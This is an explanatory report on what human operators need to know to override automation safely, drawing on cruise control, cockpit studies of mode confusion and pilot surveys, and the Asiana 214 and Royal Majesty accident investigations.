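# Automation transparency and operator mental models: what operators must know to override a system safely

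## What does an operator need to know before overriding an automatic system?

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person, the operator, sets its goals, watches it work and steps in when it does the wrong thing. Airline pilots work this way with an autopilot, as do nuclear control-room crews, ships' officers and drivers who use cruise control. An override is any action the operator takes to stop, reverse or replace what the automation is doing. Most research on what operators need to know to override safely has been on airline cockpits, with less on ships, cars, nuclear plants and machine-learning systems.

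*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a US National Research Council workshop report, broadly defines supervisory control as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. In its stricter definition, a computer sits between the operator and the process. The computer closes the control loop by repeatedly reading sensors, working out corrections and moving the machinery, without waiting for the operator. The operator sets the starting conditions, receives information and occasionally makes adjustments. This removes most of the manual work, but the system still depends on human decisions and is vulnerable to mistakes in them.

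Cruise control is one of the simplest automatic systems, but it can surprise a driver in most of the ways that cockpit automation can surprise a pilot. The driver accelerates to the desired speed and presses a switch. A computer then measures the car's speed and adjusts the engine to hold it at the set speed. Pressing the brake cancels cruise control, and the "resume" switch restores the old set speed. Pressing the accelerator only suspends it, so the car returns to the set speed when the driver lets go.

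### Modes and mental models

A mode is a setting in which a system follows one set of rules, so the same input can have different effects in different modes. Toyota's *Cruise control* describes a car in which one switch serves as both "+" and "RES". While cruise control is running, a short press raises the set speed by 1 mph. After the driver cancels it, the same press returns the car to the earlier set speed. Suppose a driver with cruise control set at 65 mph brakes to 45, forgets that braking cancelled the system, and presses the switch to go 1 mph faster. The car will instead accelerate toward 65 mph. The driver has made a mode error, which is an action that suits one mode but is taken while the system is in another.

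Sarter and Woods (1993) point out in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* that a mode error requires both an operator who has lost track of the mode and a machine in which the same action does different things in different modes. On simple devices, the operator causes every mode change. More automated systems also make indirect mode changes, which happen without a direct command, for instance when the system reaches a programmed target or acts to keep the operator out of an unsafe condition. Cruise control has a few of these. Toyota's cancels itself if the driver unfastens the seat belt, and few people would expect that to slow the car.

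An automation surprise occurs when an automatic system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. For example, a driver who unclips the seat belt while reaching for something on the back seat may be surprised when the car begins to slow. Whether this surprises the driver depends on their mental model, which is the set of beliefs about how the system behaves that they use to predict what it will do.

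Endsley (1994), in *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Human Decision Making*, adopts an account by John Holland and colleagues of how people build such models. It takes a little notation. Let *w* be the true state of the car and the road, and let *M(w)* be the true state a moment later. No driver holds all of *w* in mind. The driver sorts it into a rough category, *P(w)*, such as "cruise control running", and has a rule, *T′*, for what follows from that category. The driver's prediction comes true when

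*T′(P(w)) = P(M(w))*

that is, when applying the rule to the category gives the category that the car in fact moves into. A driver can go wrong in either function. One who takes a cancelled system for a running one has made an error in *P*. Another driver may know perfectly well that cruise control is running, press the accelerator to pass a lorry, and expect the car to stay at the higher speed afterwards. That error is in *T′*, and looking harder at the dashboard will not cure it.

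People refine both functions by comparing what they predicted with what happened. They also have default expectations, which apply until a cue triggers an exception. For example, a driver may expect the car to hold the set speed except on a steep descent, where it may run faster. Someone who has only driven in flat country may never have learned that exception. Sarter and Woods see this as a general difficulty, because well-engineered automation works in routine cases and any one operator therefore seldom meets the cases that would correct their mental model.

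### Situation awareness

A mental model is general knowledge, so an operator can have a good one and still be wrong about what is happening now. Knowledge of the current situation is called situation awareness, which Endsley defines in three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant things in the surroundings, level 2 is understanding what they mean for the operator's goals, and level 3 is projecting what they will do in the near future.

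A driver with plain cruise control set to 65 mph comes up behind a lorry doing 50. At level 1, the driver sees the set speed on the display, the lorry a hundred yards ahead, and the gap shrinking. At level 2, the driver understands that plain cruise control regulates speed, not distance, so the car won't slow down for the lorry by itself. At level 3, the driver projects that the gap will be gone in about fourteen seconds. Endsley notes that a beginner may do as well as an expert at level 1 but fall well short at level 2.

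In this example, level 2 depends on the mental model. The driver must already know what cruise control leaves out to see the number on the dashboard as a reason to brake. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) draws the same distinction between relatively stable mental models and a picture of the situation that needs constant updating. Updating takes time because an operator has to watch for a while to judge speeds and trends, and one who has just looked up has not done so. Endsley argues that even the best-trained people will choose the wrong action if their picture of the situation is wrong. Psychologists have since developed objective measures of situation awareness, so this claim can be tested.

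### Two opposite meanings of "transparent"

An obvious way to help operators is to make the automation transparent, but engineers use that word in two nearly opposite senses. Alonso and de la Puente (2018), in *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, call it a "suitcase" word, Marvin Minsky's term for a word with several meanings packed into it. In remote handling, where a distant robot arm copies a person's movements of a control, engineers call the equipment transparent when the person does not feel it and seems to touch the remote object directly. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, label this sense "seeing-through". In the other sense, "seeing-into", the designer makes the automation visible by showing the operator what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. For a cruise control, the first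 sense would mean having no lamp or number on the dashboard, while the second would mean showing more information there than most cars do.

Human factors, the discipline that studies how people work with equipment, uses "transparency" in the second sense, and so does the rest of this report, because an operator who may have to take over must be able to judge how well the automation is performing. An operator who does not notice the system has no grounds for stepping in. Observability is a closely related term for the degree to which an operator can tell from the displays and controls what the automation is doing and will do next. Whether more observability improves performance is a question for experiments.

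The first sense is appropriate for some systems. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report on nuclear plants for the US Department of Energy, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) give electronic stability control as a reasonable example. It silently corrects a car's loss of grip during braking and steering and saves thousands of lives a year, and they see little technical reason to show drivers how it works. They also expect that displaying everything would overload the operator.

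That seems right but incomplete, because stability control can affect other functions that the driver is using. Kia's *To temporarily cancel Cruise Control* describes a car in which cruise control cancels whenever stability control operates. A function that the driver had no need to know about then changes the state of one that the driver is supervising. The designer therefore has to consider which other functions a hidden function affects, as well as whether it works reliably by itself.

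Skraaning and colleagues caution that an operator who can see exactly what a machine is doing may still have no means of changing it.

### Five things to know

The aviation researcher Earl Wiener used to say that pilots in highly automated cockpits most often ask three questions: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Sarter and Woods, who quote him, add a fourth, "how in the world did we get into that mode?" These four questions are about monitoring a system, but an operator who is about to act also needs to know how the system will react. The following list keeps Wiener's three questions, in a slightly different form, and adds two about the override itself. It is a working list made for this reference, to be tested in later sections, and nobody has validated the five items as a set.

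1. *What the system is doing now.* Cruise control may be off, switched on but idle, holding a speed, or suspended under the driver's foot. On the Toyota, a white indicator with no number means that it is off, and a green indicator with a green number means that it is holding that speed. If the number appears in reversed colours, the car is going faster than the set speed. On the Kia, cancelling makes the set speed disappear while the cruise indicator stays lit. A driver who checks only the indicator will conclude that the system is still at work.

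2. *From which inputs, and towards which target.* Plain cruise control works from the car's own speed towards the set speed. Adaptive cruise control also measures the distance to the vehicle ahead. Some cars have both, and in the one that Mazda's *Cruise Control Function* describes, the driver changes from adaptive to plain by holding down a mode switch. On an empty road the two feel the same, because each holds the set speed. The difference shows only when a slower car appears, which is a bad moment to discover it.

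3. *What it will do next.* Usually it will go on holding the speed. But it may let the car run too fast down a steep hill, and it may drop out if the car slows too much. The threshold varies. Toyota's system cancels at roughly 10 mph below the set speed, while Kia's *Cruise Control will be temporarily canceled when* gives a figure of 20 mph. A driver who changes cars can bring along a prediction that was correct the day before.

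4. *How it will respond to the operator's action.* The brake and the accelerator both override cruise control, with very different sequels. After braking, the driver has charge of the speed until further notice. After accelerating, the driver has charge only while the pedal is down. On one Land Rover model with adaptive cruise control, pressing the accelerator while following another car brings up the message "CRUISE OVERRIDE", and the automation takes over again on release. "Resume" has conditions as well. On the Mazda it restores the old speed at 16 mph or above, unless the car has meanwhile fallen below 13 mph, in which case the driver has to set the speed afresh.

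5. *How to stop it, and what else stops with it.* Drivers can cancel cruise control with the brake or a button, but cancelling is not the same as switching off. Kia is explicit that the system stays on after cancellation, so that a touch of the resume switch will bring the old speed back. Other functions may go too. When a Mazda driver leaves adaptive for plain cruise control, the car also stops giving distance warnings and stops braking for the vehicle ahead. Someone who only wanted to be rid of the automatic following distance has lost those as well.

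Not every override requires knowledge of all five items. A driver who sees brake lights ahead needs to know only that the brake pedal slows the car, because pressing it also cancels cruise control. Requiring so little knowledge is a merit of the design. The other items matter more before the emergency, when the driver has to notice a reason to act, and after it, when the driver releases the pedal.

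The operator also learns these things in different ways. The current mode and target can change from one minute to the next, so a display has to show them. The response to the brake and the loss of the distance warnings are the same every time, so a driver can learn about them beforehand if they are in the manual. To predict what the system will do next, the driver has to combine a rule learned earlier with a state just read off the dashboard.

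## How well do pilots understand their cockpit automation?

Airline pilots can generally operate their automation in ordinary flight, but simulator studies show that many cannot predict what it will do in situations they seldom meet. Surveys of working pilots suggest a milder problem, with pilots reporting two or three confusing episodes a year that rarely do harm. Both findings can be true, partly because pilots can only report the confusion they notice.

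Most of this research concerns the flight management system, a set of computers and controls that can fly an airliner along a programmed route. Pilots type the route, with its altitudes and speeds, into a keyboard unit with a small screen. For quicker changes, they use the mode control panel, a row of knobs and buttons. They dial in one target, such as a new altitude, and press the button for the mode that will reach it. The mode display, a line of abbreviations on the main flight display, shows which modes are active. The autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers, has its own modes.

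An entry pilots make in one part of the automation can affect an instruction they gave in another. Sarter and Woods describe a Boeing 737-300 crew whom air traffic control had kept at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did not update the cruising altitude in the computer. At the point where the programmed descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while the crew worked out why. Once they had started the descent, the computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path, and the speed rose to the aircraft's limit.

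That story comes from a survey of 737-300 pilots at one airline. About two-thirds of the 135 who replied agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Among pilots new to cockpits with computer displays, 54% agreed with the second statement, compared with 11% of the 19 who had flown one before. Sarter and Woods sent out 887 questionnaires, and pilots with a story to tell may have been more likely to reply, so these percentages are unreliable estimates for all 737-300 pilots. The stories were more useful because they showed what an experiment should test.

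### The 737-300 experiment

Sarter and Woods built a test flight around problems from the survey and others they had seen while watching ten crews in training. Twenty airline pilots flew it one at a time in a stationary 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen already flew the 737-300 in regular service and averaged about 1,000 hours in cockpits with computer displays. The other six were about to finish their training on it. The simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco took 60 minutes. An instructor in the second seat played both the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer behind them triggered failures and recorded the pilot's actions and answers on a prepared sheet.

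During the flight, pilots did routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The experimenters also tested pilots' knowledge of the system's behaviour and their mode awareness, meaning whether they could tell which part of the system was in control, what its target was and what it would do next. Some tests were simulator events, such as the loss of a radio signal. Others were questions, asked during quiet parts of the flight, about what the pilot would do or expect.

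Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with the routine jobs, but more than 14 had difficulty with seven of the other probes. For example, only five could name both main indications on the mode display during the takeoff roll, and three could name neither. Only five knew that the go-around mode, used to break off a landing and climb away, becomes available below a height of 2,000 feet.

Some of this is exam knowledge, and a pilot might fly safely for years without being able to recite that height. Three of the probes matter more here because in each the pilot has to override the automation or take over from it at short notice.

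### Aborting a takeoff at 40 knots

Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abandon it at about 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The speed is important because of how the autothrottle works on the 737-300:

1. The pilot moves the thrust levers partly forward and presses a button. The autothrottle then pushes them the rest of the way to takeoff thrust.
2. Until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the autothrottle keeps driving the levers toward takeoff thrust. If the pilot pulls them back and lets go, they move forward again.
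3. At 64 knots the autothrottle changes mode without any command. It now leaves the levers where they are, and the pilot can move them freely.

Pulling the levers back is therefore enough at 70 knots, but at 40 the pilot must also disconnect the autothrottle. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left that step out. They said they would pull back the levers, apply reverse thrust and brake by hand. When the experimenters asked directly whether they would also disconnect the autothrottle, three realised what they had missed. Two more were unsure and suggested holding the levers back "just in case". Only four pilots had included the step unprompted, and one of those thought it was standard procedure and did not know what would happen without it.

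Most of these pilots did not know how the autothrottle would respond to their action, which is the fourth item on the list in the previous section. They did know the current state, since the question told them that the autothrottle was on and stressed the speed. A better view of the mode display would have helped only a pilot who already knew what the two takeoff modes meant for the levers.

This result calls for caution because the pilots only described an aborted takeoff. A pilot with a hand on the levers would feel them push forward and might well hold them back without understanding the modes. Some pilots argued this afterwards, but Sarter and Woods doubt it, because a pilot who does not expect the levers to move has no reason to keep hold of them. Answering the question was also easier than handling a real emergency, since the aircraft was standing still and the pilots had time to think.

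Only twenty pilots took part, but so many left the step out that the result holds despite the small sample. If they had been chosen at random, the share of such pilots who leave it out would very probably be between 56% and 94%. Because they were volunteers, that range is only a rough guide.

### Leaving an approach and losing the glideslope

In approach mode, an airliner follows two radio beams down to the runway, the localizer for direction and the glideslope for height. Sarter and Woods asked the pilots what they would do if the aircraft was already following both beams and a controller told them to change heading and altitude to avoid other traffic. On the 737-300, pilots could leave the mode in three ways: pressing the go-around buttons on the thrust levers, switching off the autopilot and both flight directors (which drive the guidance bars on the display), or retuning one of the radios.

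Three pilots knew all three methods of cancelling the approach mode, three knew two of them, and seven knew none. The remaining seven suggested at least one method that works and at least one that doesn't. Six pilots in all thought that pressing the approach button a second time would cancel the mode, and five thought that selecting a different vertical mode would.

Pilots need only one of the three correct methods, so knowing just two is not a serious gap. The 14 pilots who knew none, or might have tried a wrong method first, are more worrying because there was other traffic nearby. Six pilots in the earlier survey had encountered the problem on real flights. In one case, a controller told a crew on their final descent to stay at their present altitude and turn left. The crew tried the altitude-hold and heading modes, but neither would engage. They found a correct method by elimination when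 they switched off all the automatic flight systems.

In the last of the three situations, the experimenters created a failure by removing the glideslope signal at about 3,000 feet. The glideslope indication and guidance bars disappeared from the main display, which gave no other sign of the failure. A warning flag appeared on a standby instrument, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. An airliner typically takes only about four minutes to descend from 3,000 feet, so several minutes is most of the approach. Nobody timed the delays, so there is no average.

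Once they had noticed the failure, 54% of the pilots could say what it meant. Only 15% knew that it would also disconnect the autopilots below 1,500 feet. Probably only 13 of the 20 pilots answered these questions, because the percentages match seven and two out of 13, and no whole number out of 20 comes to 54%.

### What experience improved

The pilots with experience in regular service did clearly better than the trainees on three tasks. When asked what happens if a pilot demands too steep a climb, nine of the 14 experienced pilots but none of the six trainees knew that the system drops the chosen climb rate and changes to another mode to protect the airspeed. Five of the six trainees could not explain how to program an intermediate descent, which gave the experienced pilots no trouble. All six trainees and half of the experienced pilots had difficulty using the programmed navigation mode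 to join a course leading away from a radio beacon.

Experienced pilots also handled modes better. Five trainees entered a new target but forgot to engage the mode that would use it, nine times in all, while two experienced pilots did this once each. The experienced pilots also chose modes to suit the situation. They preferred the mode control panel near the ground because it was quick, and the keyboard at high altitude when they had time.

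Sarter and Woods report no comparable advantage for the aborted takeoff, the escape from approach mode or the lost glideslope. That makes sense, because pilots rarely meet these situations in service and can stick to a few familiar functions and avoid those they are unsure of. But some gaps had little to do with emergencies. Five of the 14 experienced pilots engaged approach mode without first dialling in a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. This is better evidence than most of the probes because it comes from what the pilots did on the simulated flight rather than from an answer to a question.

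Several pilots were unaware of these gaps. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. If that is common, pilots' own accounts of how well they understand their automation will understate the problem.

### Later aircraft and what pilots look at

Sarter and Woods went on to study the Airbus A320, a later design than the 737-300. Its automation does more on its own and has more authority. They collected A320 pilots' reports of surprises and then ran a full-mission simulation, which reproduces a whole flight and its duties. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred. Pilots also seemed to have more opportunities to step in late or not at all, possibly because the A320's automation acts more independently and its parts are more closely linked.

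Neither 737-300 study recorded where the pilots were looking. Sarter later did this with Randall Mumaw, then at Boeing, and the psychologist Christopher Wickens (Mumaw, 2000, *What's it doing now?*). Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles while equipment tracked their eyes. They then took a test on their knowledge of the automation. The researchers had planted several problems in the flight, including false indications on the mode display.

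The pilots watched basic flight information such as speed and altitude far more than they watched the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and they often missed changes that the system made by itself. In 2001 the same three researchers put the usual share of viewing time on the mode display at under 5%. That could be enough if pilots read the display when it changes, since its few letters take only a moment to read.

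One of the planted problems shows that pilots can look at a mode without understanding its effect. During the cruise, the researchers put the aircraft into a mode that would hold its altitude instead of starting the programmed descent. Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* reports that only four of the 20 pilots had the right mode in place by the time the descent was due. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the wrong mode but not corrected it. Many were surprised when the aircraft stayed level.

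A more conspicuous display might have been enough for the seven pilots who never looked. It would have done little for the nine who did look unless it also showed what the mode meant for the descent. The eye-tracking data cannot show whether those nine failed to take in the letters or read them but misunderstood them. Mumaw and Billman warn that people can look at a display while thinking about something else, and that they notice some changes through peripheral vision. The pilots' responses to the mode are firmer evidence than the eye-tracking data.

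Pilots who don't look at the mode display are not always making a mistake. *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (2022) cites research by Peter Polson and Denis Javaux, who argue that pilots learn to recognise a mode change from other cues, such as the thrust levers moving or the aircraft beginning a manoeuvre. This works well when the pilot ordered the change and knows what should follow, but less well when the system has changed modes by itself and the aircraft's behaviour doesn't change for a while, as with the missed descent.

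Other research is consistent with the 747-400 study. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, mentions a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers caused vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The mode display showed every change normally, yet 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended path. Rosenkrans also quotes a 2004 Boeing paper reporting that pilots miss 30–40% of mode display changes, even though a green box appears briefly around each new mode. Mumaw co-wrote that paper, so the figure may rest partly on the same 20 pilots and should not count as fully independent confirmation.

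Pilots give a much more favourable account of their own monitoring. Hemant Bhana surveyed about 275 pilots at one US airline for AeroSafety World (2010). When starting a climb or descent, levelling off or making a similar change, 76% said they deliberately check the mode 86–100% of the time, the highest band in the survey. Only 20% chose that band for checking the mode after an interruption. The airline's manual had a bold-type instruction to verify the modes in all phases of flight, but very little about doing so after an interruption. Bhana concludes that clear written procedures work. They may, but pilots who know the rule also know which answer is expected, and nobody compared their answers with what they did in the cockpit.

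Carelessness does not explain all of this. A 2020 NASA review concludes that no pilot can be completely aware of the situation in the busier parts of a flight, and that urging pilots to stay vigilant will not solve the problem. It also found that nobody has identified a meaningful scanning pattern across the full set of cockpit displays. According to the review, skilled monitoring depends on knowing what to expect, so that a wrong value stands out. A pilot with a faulty mental model will expect the wrong things and may look straight at a warning sign without recognising it.

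### How often pilots meet mode confusion

Simulator studies are designed to provoke confusion, so they cannot show how often it happens on ordinary flights. To estimate that, De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise* (2017). They estimated that each pilot has about three automation surprises a year, or roughly one every hundred flights, based on the sample's median of 28 flights a month. Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state. They estimate that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report every one to three years.

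The Brazilian survey asked more narrowly about mode confusion, in which the pilot believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another, or does not know how the mode behaves. In June 2021, 145 pilots answered, most of whom flew the Boeing 737. They reported an average of two cases in the previous year, though a third reported none. (*Automation Surprise*, an article on the news site Avi-Go, credits what is evidently this survey to a researcher named Joris Field, apparently by mistake.) The combined control of height and speed was the most confusing part of flight control for 89% of the pilots. The three modes that had confused the most pilots all belonged to the programmed vertical navigation function, which had also produced many of the complaints from 737-300 pilots some thirty years earlier, so the early studies are still relevant on this point despite their old aircraft.

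In both surveys, pilots usually discovered the problem themselves. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) reports that 89% of the Dutch pilots did so, while 7% learned of it from an alert and 5% from the other pilot. In the Brazilian survey, 81% discovered it themselves, 17% learned of it from a colleague and 1% from an alert. These figures may overstate how well pilots catch their own confusions, because surveys miss the ones that nobody discovers and pilots may be less likely to recall the ones that somebody else discovers.

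Rosenkrans recounts one such case from the incident-reporting system that NASA runs for US aviation. A 737-700 was turning to a heading the captain had selected when it hit turbulence from the aircraft ahead. The automation dropped out of heading mode, and neither pilot noticed. The aircraft went about 70 degrees off course before a controller corrected them.

In the Brazilian survey, 53% of pilots with more than 12,000 flight hours reported no mode confusion in the past year, compared with 12% of those with fewer than 4,000. Less experienced pilots also reported more surprises in the Dutch survey. Experience probably does reduce everyday confusion, as it did for routine mode handling in the 737-300 experiment. But experienced pilots may also notice fewer of their own errors or be less willing to report them, and the survey answers don't show how much each of these contributes to the difference.

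Pilots' explanations of what went wrong may also be unreliable. In 63% of the Dutch cases, the pilot named a system malfunction as one of the causes, while only 19% named a lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems. De Boer and Dekker think most of these reported malfunctions were really misunderstandings, since aircraft systems are very reliable. This is plausible and fits the simulator finding that pilots often don't know the limits of their knowledge, but it is still an inference, because nobody checked the pilots' accounts against maintenance or flight records.

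The broadest official review is the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2013 report *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, written by a government and industry group set up in 2006. According to the Brazilian survey's summary, the report found that mode confusion errors continued to occur, and that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and hesitated to intervene. Avi-Go says the report found that automation surprise played a part in 23% of the accidents and 45% of the incidents reviewed. These figures are second-hand, from the article that seems to have misattributed the Brazilian survey, so they are best treated as rough. Even if exact, they would describe only flights on which something had already gone wrong, so they are compatible with a survey in which nine out of ten surprises had no consequences.

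## How do hidden modes mislead a trained operator?

A hidden mode is one that the operator cannot easily identify from the displays and controls. Even a well-trained operator can then make a mode error, acting as if the system were in a different mode. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that crews mostly discover the mismatch when the aircraft behaves unexpectedly, not from the displays. By then they may have little time to recover.

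In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) analysed 234 incident reports from 2012 in which airline crews described unexpected automation behaviour. In 149 of them (64%), the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed.

Woods and Sarter think surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the system acts without an immediately preceding command, the operator's mental model has a gap, and the displays give weak feedback about what the system is doing and will do. Training can narrow the gap, but the other two conditions are properties of the design.

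### How operators lose track of a mode

Hidden modes mislead operators most simply when a control's effect depends on the mode, as with the 737-300's thrust levers during takeoff. A pilot who is wrong about the mode doesn't know how the system will respond to the operator's action, which is the fourth item on the five-item list.

Indirect mode changes, which happen without the operator selecting a new mode, hide what the system is doing now. Operators tend to assume that the system is still in the mode they last selected, and they have no action of their own to remind them that it changed. On the 737-300, a certain speed or a protection limit can trigger the change. On the Boeing 777, reaching the target altitude ends one of the autothrottle's modes, according to Code7700's *Trust Verify Adjust Escape*.

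A crew member can also change the mode accidentally. In 1972, an Eastern Air Lines jet crashed near Miami while its crew was dealing with an apparent landing-gear fault. According to a summary by the research organisation MITRE, a light force on the control wheel had disengaged the altitude-hold mode, and nobody in the cockpit heard the altitude warning.

Modes in different subsystems can interact, leaving the operator unsure which inputs the automation is using or what its target is. An airliner's autopilot affects speed by raising or lowering the nose, while the autothrottle does so through the engines. A pilot who understands one may still be wrong about what the two will do together. In 2009 a Turkish Airlines 737 crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam after its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, gave false readings. The crew was using the right-hand autopilot.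 Dekker (2023), in a human-factors report on the accident, argues that their training and manuals could have led them to think the left altimeter no longer mattered. It was still supplying the autothrottle, which kept the engines at idle while the autopilot held the nose up to stay on the glideslope. The speed fell below the landing speed during the 30 seconds in which the crew was finishing the landing checklist.

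Even when the system displays its mode, the operator may not know which mode is active. The label is usually a few letters long and may be some distance from where the operator is looking, so the operator may not read or understand it. The wording can also mislead. The Boeing 777 displays "HOLD" when its autothrottle has stopped controlling the speed, although in ordinary English holding a speed means keeping it.

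Operators often get no signal when an expected change fails to happen. The 747-400 pilots who missed their descent saw an aircraft flying level, as it had been a minute before. To notice the problem, an operator has to remember what change was due and when. Until then, the operator is wrong about the third item, what the system will do next, because they still expect a change that is not coming.

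### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 with 307 people on board struck a sea wall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died. The pilot flying was a captain still training on the 777. The instructor beside him was an experienced 777 captain on his first flight in that role, and a third pilot was observing. The weather was clear enough for them to land by eye.

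The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) and the slides from an NTSB investigator's presentation describe the following sequence:

1. A controller asked the crew to keep to 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway. The crew managed the descent poorly and reached that point well above the normal path.
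2. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude dialled into the mode control panel. That altitude was 3,000 feet, ready for a missed approach, and the aircraft was already below it. The automation therefore began a climb.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into hold mode, in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots noticed the change.
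4. The pilot lowered the nose and asked for the flight directors to be switched off. Had both been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have returned to speed mode and kept the aircraft at 137 knots. But the crew's switching always left at least one of them on.
5. At 500 feet the speed was down to 137 knots and still falling. The engines were at idle, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. Either of the last two was reason enough to break off the landing, but the crew continued.
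6. At about 200 feet the crew realised that they were low and slow. They began to climb away below 100 feet, with the speed near 110 knots, when the aircraft could no longer do it.

Step 2 went wrong because the pilot had apparently forgotten that he set the altitude to 3,000 feet himself less than a minute earlier, as an NTSB speaker told the Flight Safety Foundation. His response to the climb was quick and, for a pilot who wanted to descend, sensible, but he did not know that it also stopped the speed control. What else stops with an override is the fifth item on the list.

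He told investigators that he was "astonished" that the autothrottle had not maintained the speed, FlightGlobal reported. He believed it would resume controlling the speed after he moved the levers by hand, and he knew of a "wake-up" feature that adds thrust when the aircraft gets too slow. An instructor had demonstrated this feature to him in a simulator, according to Informa Markets. The demonstration did not cover hold mode, in which the autothrottle is still connected but will not wake up at low speed as it would if fully disconnected.

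Both *P* and *T′*, as defined in the first section, were wrong. The pilot put the aircraft in the wrong category because he had not noticed the hold mode. His rule was also wrong, because he expected the autothrottle to protect the speed in every mode. A larger "HOLD" label might have corrected the first error, but a pilot with his beliefs could have read it and still felt safe.

On older aircraft, a pilot had to disconnect the autothrottle to adjust the thrust briefly. The NTSB investigator Roger Cox explains that hold mode instead lets the autothrottle sense the pilot's hand on the levers and give way. But hold mode also left the Asiana aircraft without protection that the pilot thought he still had. In Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash*, Cox said that if the wake-up feature had worked in hold mode, thrust would probably have increased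 20 seconds before impact, which might have prevented the accident.

The NTSB listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot among the contributing causes, along with their inadequate description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training. Investigators found that the two main 777 pilots' manuals did not mention that switching off the autopilot and both flight directors resets the autothrottle to speed mode. Board member Robert Sumwalt said of the logic as a whole, "If you piece it all together, you could understand this," but nobody had presented it clearly to this pilot, according to the pilots' association AOPA. The NTSB (2014) asked the Federal Aviation Administration for a special design review of how the 777's automation controls airspeed.

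The board's statement of probable cause put the crew's errors first: they mismanaged the descent, monitored the airspeed poorly and decided too late to climb away. It also included the unintended loss of automatic speed control. The pilot had selected "flight level change" without calling it out, although the airline's procedures required him to. The instructor was probably attending to the flaps at that moment and missed the selection. Fatigue had likely degraded the crew's performance too.

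The aircraft had a low-speed alert, but its designers had intended it for cruising flight. The NTSB concluded that an alert for the approach may need to account for height and engine response time. At San Francisco, a warning that came shortly before a stall was too late to be useful.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board. At 10:25 the next evening it ran aground ten miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (NTSB, 1997) traced the error to a loose cable on the roof of the bridge.

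The cable connected the antenna to the ship's GPS receiver, which supplied the ship's position to the autopilot. About 52 minutes after departure the connection failed, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating each new position from the last one using only the compass heading and measured speed. This method did not account for the sideways push of wind and current. An east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship off its track for about 33 hours. The ship drifted 17 miles in that time, an average of about half a knot, which nobody on a large ship would feel.

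The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm. It had a connection for a louder external alarm, but the installer had left it unused. After the chirps, the receiver displayed, in very small letters, "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which meant that it had no satellite position. Nothing changed on the console where the officer on watch usually sat, and the receiver was behind it, in the chart room.

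Two manufacturers had made different assumptions about the link between the receiver and the autopilot. Raytheon's receiver marked its positions as invalid, and its designers assumed that any connected device would check the mark. STN Atlas, which built the autopilot, assumed that a device identifying itself as GPS would send only satellite positions, and had not programmed the autopilot to look for the mark. The industry standard for such links had no way to signal dead reckoning, but the NTSB still thought that STN Atlas should have made its autopilot check.

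Another safeguard also failed. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. With satellite data, the alarm compared two independent estimates. Once the receiver switched modes, both devices used the same compass and speed log. Both ignored the drift, so their estimates had approximately the same error, and the difference between them stayed near zero however large that error became.

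The officers had good reason to trust this alarm. On earlier voyages, short losses of satellite data had made the map jump on the radar screen and had usually set off the alarm. The officers had learned to expect an alarm when the position was bad, and had probably never seen a bad position without one. The NTSB compared this to what Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry called a primary/backup inversion, in which people stop watching the main indication and rely on the alarm meant to back it up.

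The ship's officers all testified that they had seen "SOL" and "DR" before and knew what they meant. Their error was mainly about the system's current state, whereas the Asiana pilot was also wrong about how the automation worked. Every hour, the officers went into the chart room to copy positions from the receiver onto a paper chart, and they apparently read the numbers without taking in the letters beside them. Because the positions came from the same faulty source, plotting them by hand only appeared to be a check.

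The ship also carried Loran-C, a radio navigation system independent of the satellites, which showed the correct position after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 5 and 6 p.m. and found their positions about a mile apart. A gap that small is hard to reconcile with a drift that had been building for more than a day, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

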